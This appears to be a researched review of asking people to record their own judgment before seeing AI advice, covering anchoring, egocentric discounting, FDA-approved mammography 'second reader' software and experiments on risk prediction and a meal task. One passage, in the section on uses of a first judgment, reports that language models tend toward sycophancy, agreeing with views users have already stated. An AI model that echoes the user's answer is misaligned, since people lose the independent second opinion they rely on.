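# Asking people for their own judgment before showing them AI evidence or advice

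## What does it mean to decide first, and what is the step meant to prevent?

In a decide-first workflow, a person studies a case and records an answer before seeing the output of an artificial intelligence (AI) system, then keeps the answer or changes it. In an advice-first workflow, the person sees the AI output before or while making up their mind. Both workflows leave the final decision with the person, and both can run on the same software. The worry behind deciding first is that people who have already seen the AI's answer will look for reasons to agree with it, so their review will add little to what the AI would have done alone.

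### One X-ray, two workflows

In *Who Goes First?*, for example, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) had 19 veterinary radiologists at the pet healthcare company Mars look for 33 possible findings in X-rays of dogs. For each finding, the radiologist used a slider to estimate how likely it was to be present, marked it present or absent, and noted whether a colleague should take a look. An AI tool also estimated each likelihood, and a red triangle appeared beside the finding's name if the tool's estimate was 60 percent or higher.

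Suppose the tool rates one finding in a dog's X-ray at 62 percent. A radiologist in the advice-first group sees the triangle beside the image as soon as she opens the page, so she examines the X-ray knowing that the tool has flagged something. If the shadow is ambiguous, she may report the finding because of the triangle, and nobody can tell afterwards whether she would have reported it on her own.

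A radiologist in the decide-first group sees the same page without the triangles or AI percentages. He looks at the same shadow, sets the likelihood at 30 percent and marks the finding absent. After working through the list, he clicks a button and the triangle appears, contradicting his answer. He can look again and switch to "present", or he can conclude that the tool has mistaken something harmless for the finding and keep his answer.

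A radiologist has some reason to be suspicious of the tool's flags. Fogliato and colleagues counted a finding as present when at least half of a panel of 10 to 13 radiologists had seen it, and by that standard only 52 percent of the flags were right. The tool was still correct on 94 percent of all its calls, but even a tool that accurate raises many false alarms when only about 7 percent of the possible findings are present. The radiologist cannot know which flags are false without reading the image.

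### The sequence, and two things that resemble it

Set out in order, the decide-first workflow has four steps:

1. The system shows the case, with no AI output in view.
2. The person records a first judgment, which may be an answer, an estimate, a shortlist or a hypothesis. The system locks it, meaning that it keeps this version on file even if the person later changes their mind.
3. The system reveals the AI output.
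4. The person keeps the first judgment or revises it, and the result is the final decision.

The second step is easy to do badly. In the Mars interface, every finding started at 0 percent and "no", so a recorded "no" could mean that the radiologist had looked and found nothing, or that they had never touched the slider. The defaults are understandable because there were 33 findings and most were absent, but an untouched default is weak evidence that anyone formed a judgment.

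Two other designs also hold back the AI output. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, built both of them, along with a decide-first version, into an online task in which people replaced the most carbohydrate-heavy ingredient of a meal. In the forced-wait design, people waited 30 seconds for the AI's suggestion while the screen showed a message that the AI was processing the image. The researchers hoped that people would use the time to form a hypothesis and then check the AI's explanation against it. Perhaps they did, but people can also wait without thinking about the task, and the system records no first judgment that would show whether they had formed a hypothesis.

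The other design showed the suggestion only when people clicked a button. The reasoning was that unsolicited advice can provoke resistance when it contradicts someone's first idea, and that people who ask for an explanation may read it more carefully. But because users choose when to click, they can still open the advice before forming their own judgment, as in an advice-first workflow, or never open it and work alone.

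### The errors at stake

Anchoring is the pull of whatever answer a person considered first. A radiologist who was inclined to say 30 percent but settles on 55 after seeing the tool's estimate of 62 has anchored on the tool's answer. People can also anchor on their own answers. A radiologist who has written down 30 percent may stay close to it even when the tool's estimate is 95. Deciding first therefore makes the person's own answer the likely anchor instead of the tool's, which helps only if that answer is a good starting point.

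Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated cue instead of searching and checking for oneself. For example, a radiologist might skim part of an image because the tool has flagged nothing there. At Mars, that would have been a mistake fairly often, since the tool failed to flag 18 percent of the findings the panel had seen.

Overreliance means accepting wrong AI advice, as when a radiologist marks a finding present because the AI wrongly flagged it. Underreliance means rejecting correct AI advice that would have fixed one's own error, as when a radiologist misses a real finding and then dismisses the AI's flag. *Appropriate reliance on GenAI*, a Microsoft review of about 50 papers by Passi, Dhanorkar and Vorvoreanu, traces both errors to misjudged ability. People overrely when they underestimate their own ability or overestimate the system's, and underrely when they do the reverse.

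Buçinca and colleagues measured overreliance as the share of cases in which people agreed with the AI when it was wrong. This measure may include people who would have made the same mistake without the AI. Asking for their judgment first shows who already had the wrong answer and who switched to it after seeing the AI's advice.

A different problem is that most experiments judge reliance by its outcome, so they can count a reasonable choice as overreliance. Passi and colleagues quote an example from the researchers Fok and Weld, in which a person is right 60 percent of the time and an AI 99.999 percent of the time. An unsure person who follows that AI has acted sensibly, even on the rare occasion when the AI is wrong.

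Cognitive forcing is a step built into a task that interrupts quick acceptance at the moment of decision and makes the person think. For example, a doctor may have to explicitly rule out one alternative diagnosis before closing a case. Deciding first is a form of cognitive forcing, and Buçinca and colleagues also count forced waits and advice on request.

### Measuring how far people move

When the judgment is a number, researchers can measure the influence of advice directly. The weight of advice is the share of the distance from first judgment to advice that a person moves when revising:

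weight of advice = (final − first) / (advice − first)

If a person first estimates 40, receives advice of 60 and ends on 46, they have moved 6 of a possible 20, so the weight is 6/20, or 0.3. A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, 0.5 means they moved halfway to it, and 1 means they adopted it outright. Someone who reacts against the advice and drops to 38 gets a negative weight, and someone who overshoots to 65 gets a weight above 1. Researchers commonly reset negative weights to 0 and weights above 1 to 1. When the advice equals the first estimate, the denominator is zero and the weight is undefined, so they leave the case out.

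The weight of advice measures how far a person moves toward the advice, which can make their estimate better or worse. If the true value in the example is 60, the person has cut their error from 20 to 14 and should have moved further. If the true value is 45, the same move has cut their error from 5 to 1, and adopting the advice in full would have raised it to 15.

The formula also needs a first judgment. An advice-first workflow doesn't produce one, so a study comparing the two workflows has to use another measure, usually accuracy or agreement with the AI. The formula doesn't suit yes-or-no decisions either, because an answer can't move part of the way from "absent" to "present". For these decisions, researchers can count how often people switch their answer after a disagreement.

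### Where the idea comes from

The formula comes from psychology experiments that developed independently of AI. *Cueing and Cognitive Conflict in Judge-Advisor Decision Making* (Sniezek and Buckley, 1995) introduced the judge-advisor system, a laboratory model of taking advice. In its standard form, one participant, the judge, estimates something such as the distance between two cities, then sees an advisor's estimate and gives a final answer. The two people usually never meet, which isolates the effect of the advice from the effects of charm, rank and politeness. Researchers can replace the advisor with an algorithm without changing the procedure much. These psychologists used the first judgment mainly for measurement, and they did not need to believe that it made anyone think better.

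Radiologists adopted the same order for a practical reason. In June 1998 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the ImageChecker M1000, a computer system that marks suspicious regions on mammograms. Under the approval statement, in FDA's *Premarket Approval (PMA)* (1998), the radiologist sees the marks only after completing the initial reading. A press office paper from the same week, FDA (1998), describes how the radiologist reviews the mammograms as usual, activates the system, looks at the highlighted areas on a monitor, and then goes back to those areas on the original film.

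The purpose was to catch oversights. The press paper estimated that for every 80 cancers that routine screening found in the United States, it missed another 20, and that in about half of the missed cases the radiologist had overlooked cancerous features on the film. In the manufacturer's studies of the device, detection rose from about 80 cancers in 100 to almost 88. In January 2002, the FDA approved a rival system, the MammoReader, for the same use after the initial reading (FDA, 2002).

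Radiologists call this arrangement computer-aided detection as a "second reader". *Computer-Aided Detection for Breast Cancer Screening in Clinical Settings* describes it as a replacement for the second radiologist who traditionally read each mammogram again, and reports that its use rose from 5 percent of US digital screening mammograms in 2003 to 83 percent in 2012.

Several studies found that the software did not improve diagnostic accuracy, according to *How well do practicing radiologists interpret the results of CAD technology?*. *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Breast Imaging* describes two studies with worse results. In the first, covering 1998 to 2002, radiologists read less accurately overall with the software. In the second, from 2011, they called more women back for further tests without detecting a larger share of cancers. These studies compared reading with the software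 to reading without it, so they do not show that the order was at fault, only that a sensible order cannot make up for an aid that adds too little. The approval statements also did not require radiologists to record their first reading, so a radiologist in a hurry could have switched the marks on early without the record showing it.

Some later software dropped the fixed order. FDA's *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022), guidance for companies that test detection software, distinguishes devices for second reading from devices for concurrent reading, whose output is available at any time during the interpretation. A second-reader study can collect the unaided and aided readings of a case in one sitting, because the unaided reading comes first anyway. A concurrent-reading study needs two sessions, and FDA recommends at least four weeks between them so that readers do not remember the cases.

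The phrase "cognitive forcing" comes from emergency medicine. *Cognitive forcing strategies in clinical decisionmaking* (2003) attributes most diagnostic errors in the emergency department to errors of thinking, and proposes that doctors learn to monitor their own reasoning and interrupt it at points where mistakes are known to be likely. *Cognitive debiasing 2* (Croskerry, Singhal and Mamede, 2013) treats these strategies as one type of forcing function, and forcing functions vary in strength. Removing concentrated potassium from hospital wards is a strong one, because it makes one dangerous mistake impossible. An "if this, then this" rule is weaker. A cognitive forcing function is weaker still in one respect, because it depends on the clinician consciously stopping to consider alternatives.

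In that paper, the closest precedent for the decide-first workflow is a habit Croskerry and colleagues call exposure control. Some emergency physicians don't read the nurse's notes until they have assessed the patient. Doctors can also discourage patients and colleagues from telling them another physician's diagnosis until they have formed their own impression. Croskerry and colleagues had no published examples to cite, so the support for exposure control then came from clinical custom and research into other kinds of judgment.

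Tests of training in cognitive forcing have given mixed results. *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* reports a randomized trial in which mental health professionals who had learned about cognitive errors and how to counter them made fewer mistakes on written cases of possible pediatric bipolar disorder. It also reports a study in which training in forcing strategies did not change medical students' error rates. Doctors also have to remember their training at the right moment, probably while busy. Software that withholds its output until the doctor enters an answer removes the need to remember, but it cannot ensure that the answer is thoughtful.

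### Two uses of a first judgment

In the clinical tradition, deciding first is meant to protect the person's own thinking. A radiologist who has marked a finding absent has already searched the image without a hint, so when the AI's triangle appears, he can weigh it against his own judgment.

A first judgment can also give the system information about what the person thinks. The Mars tool's percentages did not depend on what the radiologist entered, but a hypothesis-driven aid gives evidence for and against the options a user is considering, so it needs those options as input. Sharing the user's view with a language model carries a risk, because these models are prone to sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a view the user has expressed. Agreement from a model that has just read the user's answer is a poor substitute for a second opinion. A designer who wants only the protection that deciding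 first provides can store the first judgment where the model has no access to it. In a hypothesis-driven aid, the model has to see at least the options, so the designer must deal with the risk of sycophancy in some other way.

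## Why should the order of judgment and advice matter?

The order matters because people reach different answers from the same evidence depending on which piece comes first. A radiologist who reasoned perfectly would combine her own reading of a shadow with a tool's estimate of 62 percent and reach the same answer in either order. Psychologists have several explanations for why real people don't, with conflicting implications for which order is safer.

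### The pull of the advice

*Is following AI advice "anchoring bias"?* (Collins, 2025) recounts the best-known demonstration of anchoring. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel rigged to stop at either 10 or 65. They asked people whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was above or below that number, and then asked them to estimate the percentage. The estimates were 25 percent among people who saw 10 and 45 percent among people who saw 65.

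The usual explanation is that people start from the number in front of them and adjust too little. *Extremeness Aversion Is a Cause of Anchoring*, which reports seven studies with 5,279 participants, traces part of this to a reluctance to make adjustments that look extreme. In one study, people were less likely to adjust by at least 6 units when the maximum adjustment was 6 than when it was 15.

If an AI's answer anchors people as the number on the wheel did, people who see it before making their own judgment will give answers too close to it, whether it is right or wrong, and people who decide first should be less affected.

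But an AI's estimate usually carries information about the case, whereas the wheel carried none about the United Nations. Collins raises this objection to an experiment in which Rastogi and colleagues asked online workers to predict whether students would pass a class. The researchers told the workers that the AI was 85 percent accurate and chose practice cases to match, although its accuracy in the main task was only around 60 percent. Workers who saw the AI's prediction did better than workers who had no AI on cases the AI got right, and worse on cases it got wrong. Rastogi and colleagues took the worse results as a sign of anchoring bias.

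We would expect both results from sensible people who believed the experimenters, so Collins has a point about the label. Agreement with wrong advice doesn't by itself show anchoring. The evidence for anchoring would be stronger if people moved toward advice even when they could see it was implausible.

### The pull of one's own answer

People also give an advisor's opinion less weight than the one they already hold, even when the advisor is just as likely to be right. Psychologists call this egocentric discounting. Yaniv and Milyavsky's *Using Advice from Multiple Sources to Revise and Improve Judgments* cites a study in which people shifted their estimates only 20 to 30 percent of the way toward the advisor's, a weight of advice of 0.2 to 0.3. When both are equally good judges, the sensible weight is 0.5.

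Yaniv and Kleinberger proposed in 2000 that people discount advice because they know their own reasons but not the adviser's. A radiologist who put the probability of a finding at 30 percent remembers his reasons, such as a rib that could explain the shadow. He sees the AI tool's estimate of 62 percent but not the reasons for it, so his own estimate seems better supported. If this explanation is right, people should discount an AI's advice less when it gives good reasons than when it gives only a number.

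Other possible explanations are that people feel committed to an answer once they have given it, or that they think they are better than the advisor. Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel (2012), in *Exploiting the Wisdom of Others to Make Better Decisions*, doubt that commitment explains their own results, because their participants answered neutral questions alone at a computer and earned money for accuracy. They also point out that people give good advice more weight than bad advice, which a general belief that they are better than their advisors would not predict. They accept, though, that commitment can be powerful when an opinion becomes public. It could therefore matter more at work, where a doctor whose first answer stays on file may not want to be seen changing it.

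Discounting also seems to grow with disagreement. Yaniv and Milyavsky asked students for the dates of 24 historical events, then showed them two, four or eight other students' estimates and let them revise. The students gave weight to estimates near their own and largely ignored distant ones. Ignoring outliers can be a good strategy, but only if they are far from most people's estimates, and these students judged distance from their own. A person who does this with an AI will resist accurate advice most when their own answer is furthest off.

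It is less certain whether people give advice steadily less weight the further it is from their initial estimate. *Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization* criticizes earlier studies for sorting either distance or weight into a few categories, which makes a steady decline hard to establish.

### Would people do better with no opinion at all?

People might use advice better if they haven't formed an opinion of their own. Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel tested this by asking 67 students to estimate the calories in 20 foods. About half of the students read the name of each food, entered an estimate, saw five other students' estimates and gave a final answer. The rest were "blindfolded". They saw six students' estimates for each food, but the food was identified only by a letter, so they had nothing to base an opinion on.

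The blindfolded students were off by an average of 66.0 calories, compared with 76.2 for the students who knew what the food was. Advice had helped the second group, whose first estimates were off by 91.2, but they kept their first answer 52.5 percent of the time. If the second group had averaged the six estimates in front of them, their error would have been 55.2. Their actual error was about what a person would get from averaging two estimates.

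In a second experiment, the researchers did not ask for a first estimate, so the students who knew the food saw its name and the advice together, as in an advice-first workflow. Their average error was 76.0, almost the same as in the first experiment, and the blindfolded students again did better, at 66.1. People seem to form an opinion as soon as they understand the question, and judge the advice by it whether or not anyone asks them to write it down. Comparing groups across two experiments is a loose test, but it gives no sign that skipping the first judgment makes people more open to advice.

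In a third experiment, students gave an estimate based on five opinions without knowing which food it was for, then learned the food's name and could revise. They changed their answer about 80 percent of the time. Learning the name raised their confidence from 44 to 60 percent, but their accuracy did not improve. Their average error was 63.9 before and 66.2 after, still well below the 78.2 of students who had known the name from the start.

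This is evidence against deciding first, since the students did best when they worked through the advice before they could think about the food. But they had five or six advisors who knew about as much as they did, so the advisors' errors partly canceled out and a student's own opinion added little. An AI tool usually gives one answer, and a person who sees that answer without seeing the case can do little except copy it. Hospitals employ radiologists to read the X-ray themselves. Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel also say that the procedure may apply less well in realistic settings, and that suspending judgment matters less when the decision maker has more expertise than the advisors.

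### When the two answers clash

Sniezek and Buckley compared judges who chose an answer before hearing from their advisors with judges who did not. Advice can suggest an answer to a judge who has not yet chosen one, or it can contradict the answer a judge has already chosen. These two effects fit the terms "cueing" and "cognitive conflict" in the title of their paper.

A contradiction may be useful if it makes people think. Pennycook (2016), in *What Makes us Think?*, proposes a three-stage model of how this happens, based on research published the year before with Fugelsang and Koehler. The model starts from a common distinction in psychology between fast, automatic intuition and slow, effortful reasoning:

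1. A problem brings one or more intuitive answers to mind.
2. If the answers conflict, the person may or may not notice.
3. If the person notices, they start to reason. They may end up defending the intuitive answer they already favored, which Pennycook calls rationalization, or they may set it aside for another, which Pennycook calls decoupling.

One problem in this research describes a group of 995 nurses and 5 doctors. Paul, a member chosen at random, lives in a beautiful home in a posh suburb and invests a lot of time in his career. Participants judge whether he is more likely to be a nurse or a doctor. The description suggests a doctor, but the numbers strongly favor a nurse. Most people answer "doctor", but they take longer to do so than when the description and the numbers support the same answer. They seem to have noticed the conflict, and probably used the extra time to justify their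 answer. Pennycook's experiments also suggest that people sometimes miss the conflict.

These are conflicts between a person's own intuitions, so applying the model to advice takes an extra step. In an advice-first workflow, the AI's answer may be the only one that comes to mind, leaving no conflict to notice. Shaw and Nave use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting AI output with minimal scrutiny, overriding both intuition and deliberation. They studied it in three experiments, where 1,372 people solved reasoning problems with an AI whose accuracy the researchers varied at random.

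A recorded first judgment makes a conflict much harder to miss. The radiologist has marked the finding absent and now sees a red triangle beside it. But the model doesn't predict what he does next. He may re-examine the image carefully, or he may spend the same minute thinking of reasons why the triangle is wrong. Longer decision times are therefore weak evidence that a decide-first workflow is helping. Researchers also need to know whether people corrected their wrong answers.

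When the person and the AI make the same mistake, deciding first produces no conflict between them. For example, a radiologist wrongly marks a finding absent, the AI shows no triangle to flag it, and he moves on, perhaps more confident than before.

### Guessing ages in both orders

In five studies, Rader, Soll and Larrick (2015), in *Pushing away from representative advice*, compared giving people advice before and after they made their own judgment. The Association for Psychological Science's *Some Advice on Advice* describes the task as guessing the age of a person in a photograph. In one online survey, 605 people could earn a small bonus for coming within three years of the right answer. Half received advice before they saw the photo. The other half guessed from the photo first, then saw the advice and could revise their guess.

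The advice was the median guess of a separate group of people, so it was better than most single guesses would have been. The researchers told participants that it was another survey taker's answer.

In all five studies, Rader and colleagues found that people who saw the advice first were less likely to give an estimate near it than people who had guessed before seeing it. They call this the push-away effect. Anchoring would predict the opposite, that people who saw the advice first would stay close to it.

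A median sits in the middle of people's guesses, so as advice it will often be close to what a person has just guessed and look right to them. Suppose the median guess for the age of a person in a photo is 40. A woman who has already guessed 41 takes the advice as confirmation and settles on 40. A man who sees the advice before the photo has no guess of his own for it to confirm. He studies the face for signs that the number is off, notices some gray hair and answers 46.

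The other findings fit this explanation. In the second study, people who saw the advice first had less confidence in it and so moved further from it. In the third, they were more likely to judge the advice unfavorably and to look for additional cues. This resembles the careful scrutiny that cognitive forcing is supposed to encourage, but here it came from seeing the advice first and led people away from a good answer.

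According to the Association for Psychological Science, when people made their own guess first and the advice was far from it, they lost confidence in the advice and tended to ignore it, as egocentric discounting would suggest.

To compare accuracy, the researchers gave 1,232 people advice of varying quality. Some of it was extreme, such as an age of 20 or 60 for a 40-year-old man. People who saw extreme advice before guessing anchored on it and were less accurate. This is better evidence of anchoring than agreement with a plausible AI, because the photo itself gave people reason to doubt the advice. When the advice was good, the push-away effect reduced the same group's accuracy. People who guessed first were more accurate, and the researchers recommend that order. Either order still led to more accurate guesses than having no advice.

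In the fifth study, people also moved their answers away from a median value in classic anchoring tasks. An experiment like the one with the wheel measures the pull of the numbers by comparing the answers of a group that saw a low number with those of a group that saw a high one. To learn whether people would move away from a sensible number in the middle, researchers also need guesses from people who have not yet seen any number.

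An important difference between the tasks could explain why these results seem to contradict the calorie experiments, in which students did best by considering the advice before they knew the food. Those students had several opinions to average and settled on an answer before they learned what the food was. The people guessing ages saw one stranger's estimate and then went straight on to the photo. A single AI prediction is closer to the age task.

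Even so, nobody had told these participants that the stranger was good at guessing ages. Someone who has heard that an AI is right 94 percent of the time may see no reason to push away from its answer, so the push-away effect may be weaker with a trusted AI. Overreliance may be the bigger worry in that case.

### The value of an independent opinion

There is also a statistical reason to decide first. Suppose two people, or a person and an AI, estimate the same quantity. Each estimate is the truth plus an error. The errors average zero over many cases and have the same variance, s². Their correlation, r, is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if the two judges always make exactly the same error. The error of the average of the two estimates then has this variance:

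(s² + s² + 2rs²) / 4 = s²(1 + r) / 2

If two judges each have a standard error (s) of 10 and their errors are unrelated, the average of their judgments has a variance of 50 and a standard error of 7.1, which is 29 percent lower than that of one judge alone. If the correlation between their errors (r) is 0.8, the variance is 90 and the standard error is 9.5, which is only 5 percent lower. If r is 1, adding the second opinion does not reduce the error.

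People's errors are often correlated even when they never talk to each other. In the calorie experiment, a single student's estimate was off by 91.2 on average, and the average of two was off by 74.1. If the students' errors had been unrelated, the average of two would have been off by about 64.5. The comparison is rough because these figures are average misses rather than standard errors, but it suggests that the students shared some wrong ideas about food. Advice that people see before making their own judgments can add to the errors they share.

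How much harm this does depends on how the person uses the advice. If they examine the case, form a view and then move halfway to the advice, their answer will correlate strongly with it, but will already include the benefit of averaging, with a standard error of 7.1. That benefit disappears if they rely on the advice instead of examining the case. A hospital that counts a radiologist's agreement as a second opinion is then mostly counting the tool's opinion twice.

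People who ask for advice can also pass their errors to the advisor. Reif, Larrick and Soll (2024), in *The inclusion of anchors when seeking advice*, found that people who reveal their own view when they ask gain less from averaging it with the advice, because the advisor's errors come to resemble theirs.

The same kind of calculation shows roughly how much accuracy people lose through egocentric discounting. If the errors are unrelated and a person moves a share w of the way to the advice, the variance of the result is s²((1 − w)² + w²). With s = 10, moving halfway gives a standard error of 7.1, and moving only 30 percent of the way gives 7.6. So a fairly stubborn person who decides first can still get most of the benefit of the advice, and does much better than the average of two judges whose errors correlate at 0.8.

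In practice the benefit is likely to be smaller, because people don't move 30 percent of the way toward the advice every time. In about half the cases, the calorie students didn't move at all and so gained nothing. Yaniv and Milyavsky cite an experiment in which one fellow student's opinion reduced people's error by about 20 percent. That is a useful gain, but Soll, Palley and Rader (2022) note in *The Bad Thing About Good Advice* that people would estimate more accurately if they gave advice more weight.

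Stubbornness adds far more error when the advisor is much better than the person. If the AI's standard error is 5 and the person's is 10, moving 30 percent of the way toward the AI's answer leaves an error of 7.2, while copying the AI leaves an error of 5. The statistical case for deciding first is therefore strongest when the person and the AI are about equally accurate and tend to make different mistakes, and the person is willing to revise their answer.

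### Most of the evidence comes from one order

To measure the weight of advice, psychologists had to ask people for a judgment before showing them the advice. *A Systematic Review of Empirical Studies on Advice-Based Decisions* (Kämmer, Choshen-Hillel and colleagues, 2023) covers 143 studies published between 2006 and 2020, of which 81.8 percent used laboratory experiments. Such experiments typically use the judge-advisor system in this decide-first order.

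Much of what psychologists know about how people take advice comes from studies in which people decided first. The finding that people move only 20 to 30 percent of the way toward an advisor's answer applies to people who have already given their own. It doesn't show that people who see an AI's answer first will discount it as much, or at all. Designers who cite this research as proof that users are stubborn may be seeing an effect of asking users to answer first.

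Agreement rates can't replace a record of people's initial judgments, because some people would have given the same answer without the advice. Rader (2015), in *Misjudging our Influence on Others*, points out the opposite mistake. An advisor who doesn't know what someone thought beforehand may believe that they ignored the advice, when in fact they moved a long way toward it from an even more distant position. In Rader's studies, advisors tended not to realize that they were missing this information unless something prompted them to think about it. A company that knows only that users agree with its AI 90 percent of the time is missing the same information, so it can't tell how much the AI changed their answers.

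Researchers can get around the problem by randomly assigning people to judge first, see the advice first, or work alone. The answers of the group working alone stand in for the first judgments that the advice-first group never gave. This shows how advice changes a group's answers on average, but not whether any particular person changed their mind.

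## In experiments with lay people, does deciding first reduce errors?

Deciding first sometimes reduces errors, but usually only slightly. Several experiments randomly assigned people to make a judgment before or after seeing an AI's output, and most found a small gain in final accuracy or none. Deciding first seems to protect people somewhat when the AI is wrong, though some still abandon a correct answer after seeing a different answer from the AI. The largest gain came from an experiment in which the AI was always right, probably because people who decided first asked for its help more often.

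### Small gains in predicting risk

Green and Chen (2019), in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, recruited people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small online jobs for pay. In one task, 1,156 people estimated how likely criminal defendants were to miss court or be arrested again before trial. In the other, 732 people estimated how likely borrowers were to default on a loan. Each person read short profiles of 40 real cases and answered in steps of 10 percentage points.

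The researchers had trained a statistical model to make the same predictions. Some participants never saw its output, and others saw its prediction beside the profile from the start. A decide-first group made a prediction, saw the model's and then predicted again. Green and Chen scored every prediction with this formula, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't:

score = 1 − (prediction − outcome)²

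A person who gives a borrower a 20 percent chance of defaulting scores 0.96 if the borrower repays and 0.36 if the borrower defaults. The average scores were:

| | Defendants | Loans |
|---|---|---|
| People without the model | 0.750 | 0.757 |
| People who saw the model's prediction at once | 0.774 | 0.802 |
| Decide-first group, first predictions | 0.772 | 0.799 |
| Decide-first group, final predictions | 0.782 | 0.813 |
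| The model alone | 0.803 | 0.823 |

Deciding first produced the best human scores in both tasks, but its lead over seeing the model's prediction at once was tiny, though statistically significant. Someone who answered 50 percent for every defendant would have scored 0.75. About 32 percent of the defendants in the sample missed court or were arrested again, so someone who answered 30 percent every time would have scored about 0.78, the same as the decide-first group. People would also have scored higher if they had copied the model's predictions.

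More surprisingly, the decide-first group did almost as well before seeing the model's prediction for a case as other people did after seeing it. They seem to have learned from the model's predictions on earlier cases. Their first predictions improved over the course of the 40 defendants, and in the lending task they improved sharply after the first loan. Part of the benefit may therefore come from practice, as people commit to an answer and then compare it with a better one, rather than from protecting their judgment against the model's influence.

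Green and Chen also found that the decide-first group didn't give the model more weight when its predictions were better. People in that group couldn't judge the model's accuracy either, and those who had seen worse predictions tended to rate it as more accurate.

Deciding first was associated with less racial disparity in how people used the model. When the model's prediction was higher than what people would otherwise have said, those who saw it immediately gave it a weight of 0.50 for black defendants and 0.12 for white defendants, a gap of 0.38. In the decide-first group, the gap was 0.07. However, the researchers had to measure the two groups differently. They compared the decide-first group's final predictions with the same people's first predictions, and the other group's predictions with the average prediction of people who had no model.

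A simpler measure, which compares people's ratings with the model's predictions, avoids that problem. Relative to those predictions, people who saw them immediately rated black defendants 2.3 percentage points higher than white defendants. The difference was 0.6 points among people who decided first.

Fogliato, Chouldechova and Lipton (2021), in *The Impact of Algorithmic Risk Assessments on Human Predictions and its Analysis*, gave online workers a similar task. Each worker read 40 profiles of convicted offenders and predicted who would be arrested again. Some saw a risk tool's prediction from the start, while others predicted first and could revise after seeing the tool's prediction. They found no clear difference between the two groups in accuracy, false alarms or missed cases. The tool was right on 67 percent of the cases that *Beyond AI advice* (2026) later reused.

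*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) reanalyzes these data and distinguishes following the AI too often or too rarely overall from following it in the wrong cases. Suppose a person and an AI disagree about ten offenders, and the AI is more likely to be right about six of them. Someone who sides with the AI all ten times follows it too often. Someone who sides with it six times follows it at the right rate, but may do so in some of the wrong cases.

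In the reanalysis, people who predicted first followed the AI at closer to the right rate but were slightly worse at choosing when to follow it. This fits Green and Chen's finding that people didn't give better predictions more weight. Deciding first may change how often people follow an AI without helping them recognize its mistakes.

### When the AI is wrong

Buçinca and colleagues simulated the AI in their meal task so that they could control its mistakes, which researchers can't do with a real prediction model. They made it right 75 percent of the time. When it was wrong, it failed to recognize the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and suggested replacing the one with the second most. For example, it might overlook the rice on a plate and suggest replacing the carrots. A person who looked at the picture had a fair chance of noticing the mistake.

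The analysis covers 199 people from Mechanical Turk, after the researchers excluded 49 who kept choosing ingredients that weren't on the plate. For each meal, participants chose an ingredient to remove and then a replacement, each from a list of about ten. They completed two sets of 12 scored meals, using a different version of the interface for each set. The AI was wrong on three meals in each set.

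One version had no AI. Two versions showed the AI's suggestion and explanation at once, and one of these also gave the AI's confidence when it was unsure. The other three used cognitive forcing: deciding first, a forced wait, or advice on request. The researchers grouped the versions for their main comparison, with these results for the choice of ingredient to remove:

| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Cognitive forcing |
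|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct, when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Agreed with the AI, when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

On meals where the AI was wrong, cognitive forcing more than tripled the share of correct answers, but people with forcing still did much worse than people with no AI. The AI's explanations listed the carbohydrate savings and similarity of flavor for each replacement. They left out the rice that the AI had failed to detect, so reading them carefully would not have been enough to find the mistake.

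Across all meals, forcing made no significant difference, perhaps because it made people a little less likely to accept good advice. A rough calculation from the rounded averages suggests that when the AI was right, people chose the correct ingredient about 72 percent of the time if they saw its suggestion at once, and about 67 percent of the time with forcing. A small loss on the nine meals the AI got right would cancel most of a large gain on the three it got wrong.

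The complete task, which also required choosing the best replacement, was much harder. People gave a fully correct answer 17 percent of the time without the AI, 35 percent when they saw its suggestion at once and 33 percent with forcing. When the AI was wrong, the figures were 18, 3 and 9 percent, in the same order. Forcing helped here too, but most people still failed, often by making a mistake that the AI had not suggested.

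Buçinca and colleagues found no significant difference among the three forcing versions, so a 30-second wait may work about as well as asking people to decide first. However, they had only about 44 people in each version with AI, too few to rule out a moderate difference.

### Effort, trust and who benefits

After each set of meals, participants rated the system on a five-point scale. They found the forcing versions more complex than the versions that showed the suggestion at once (an average of 2.95 against 2.64). They also trusted the AI slightly less (3.72 against 3.91) and were slightly less keen to use the system often (3.62 against 3.78), but neither of these two differences was statistically significant. They found the task equally difficult with and without forcing.

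Buçinca and colleagues describe a trade-off in which people least like the designs that best reduce overreliance. Much of the support for this comes from correlations showing that people who trusted and liked the system less did better when the AI was wrong. This could mean that effective cognitive forcing annoys people. But someone who notices an AI mistake, such as missing the rice, also has a good reason to trust the system less. In that case, the lower rating results from good judgment and isn't a drawback of the design.

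The researchers also asked whether forcing widens the gap between people who enjoy demanding mental work and people who don't. They measured this personality trait, called Need for Cognition, with four questions and split the participants at the median. Over all meals, the higher group chose the right ingredient 67 percent of the time and the lower group 44 percent.

When the AI was wrong, forcing helped both groups choose correct ingredients by similar amounts, raising the share from 8 to 29 percent in the higher group and from 9 to 26 percent in the lower group. The gains differed more for fully correct answers, which rose from 2 to 11 percent in the higher group and from 3 to about 6 percent in the lower group. Only the higher group's gain in fully correct answers was statistically significant. This is weak evidence that the groups benefited unequally, because one group's gain can easily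 be significant and the other's not, even when the true gains are the same.

The higher group was also more likely to agree with the AI when it was wrong. When suggestions were shown from the start, its members chose the AI's wrong ingredient 77 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent in the lower group. Both groups were equally unlikely to choose the right ingredient, but the lower group more often chose a different wrong one. A low rate of agreement with bad advice can therefore come from confusion as well as from catching the AI's mistakes.

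Oddly, people who enjoy thinking trusted the AI less with forcing (an average of 3.56, versus 3.89 without it) and were less keen to use the forcing versions. Among people who enjoy thinking less, average trust was 3.93 either way. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that stricter forcing might suit people less willing to make an effort, and that systems could use forcing only when it is likely to change the decision.

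### Correct answers that people gave up

People in the decide-first version of the meal task gave their first answers under the same conditions as people with no AI, so about half of those answers were probably right on the meals that the AI got wrong. If their final accuracy on those meals was near the 27 percent average for forcing, many people must have replaced a correct answer with a wrong one.

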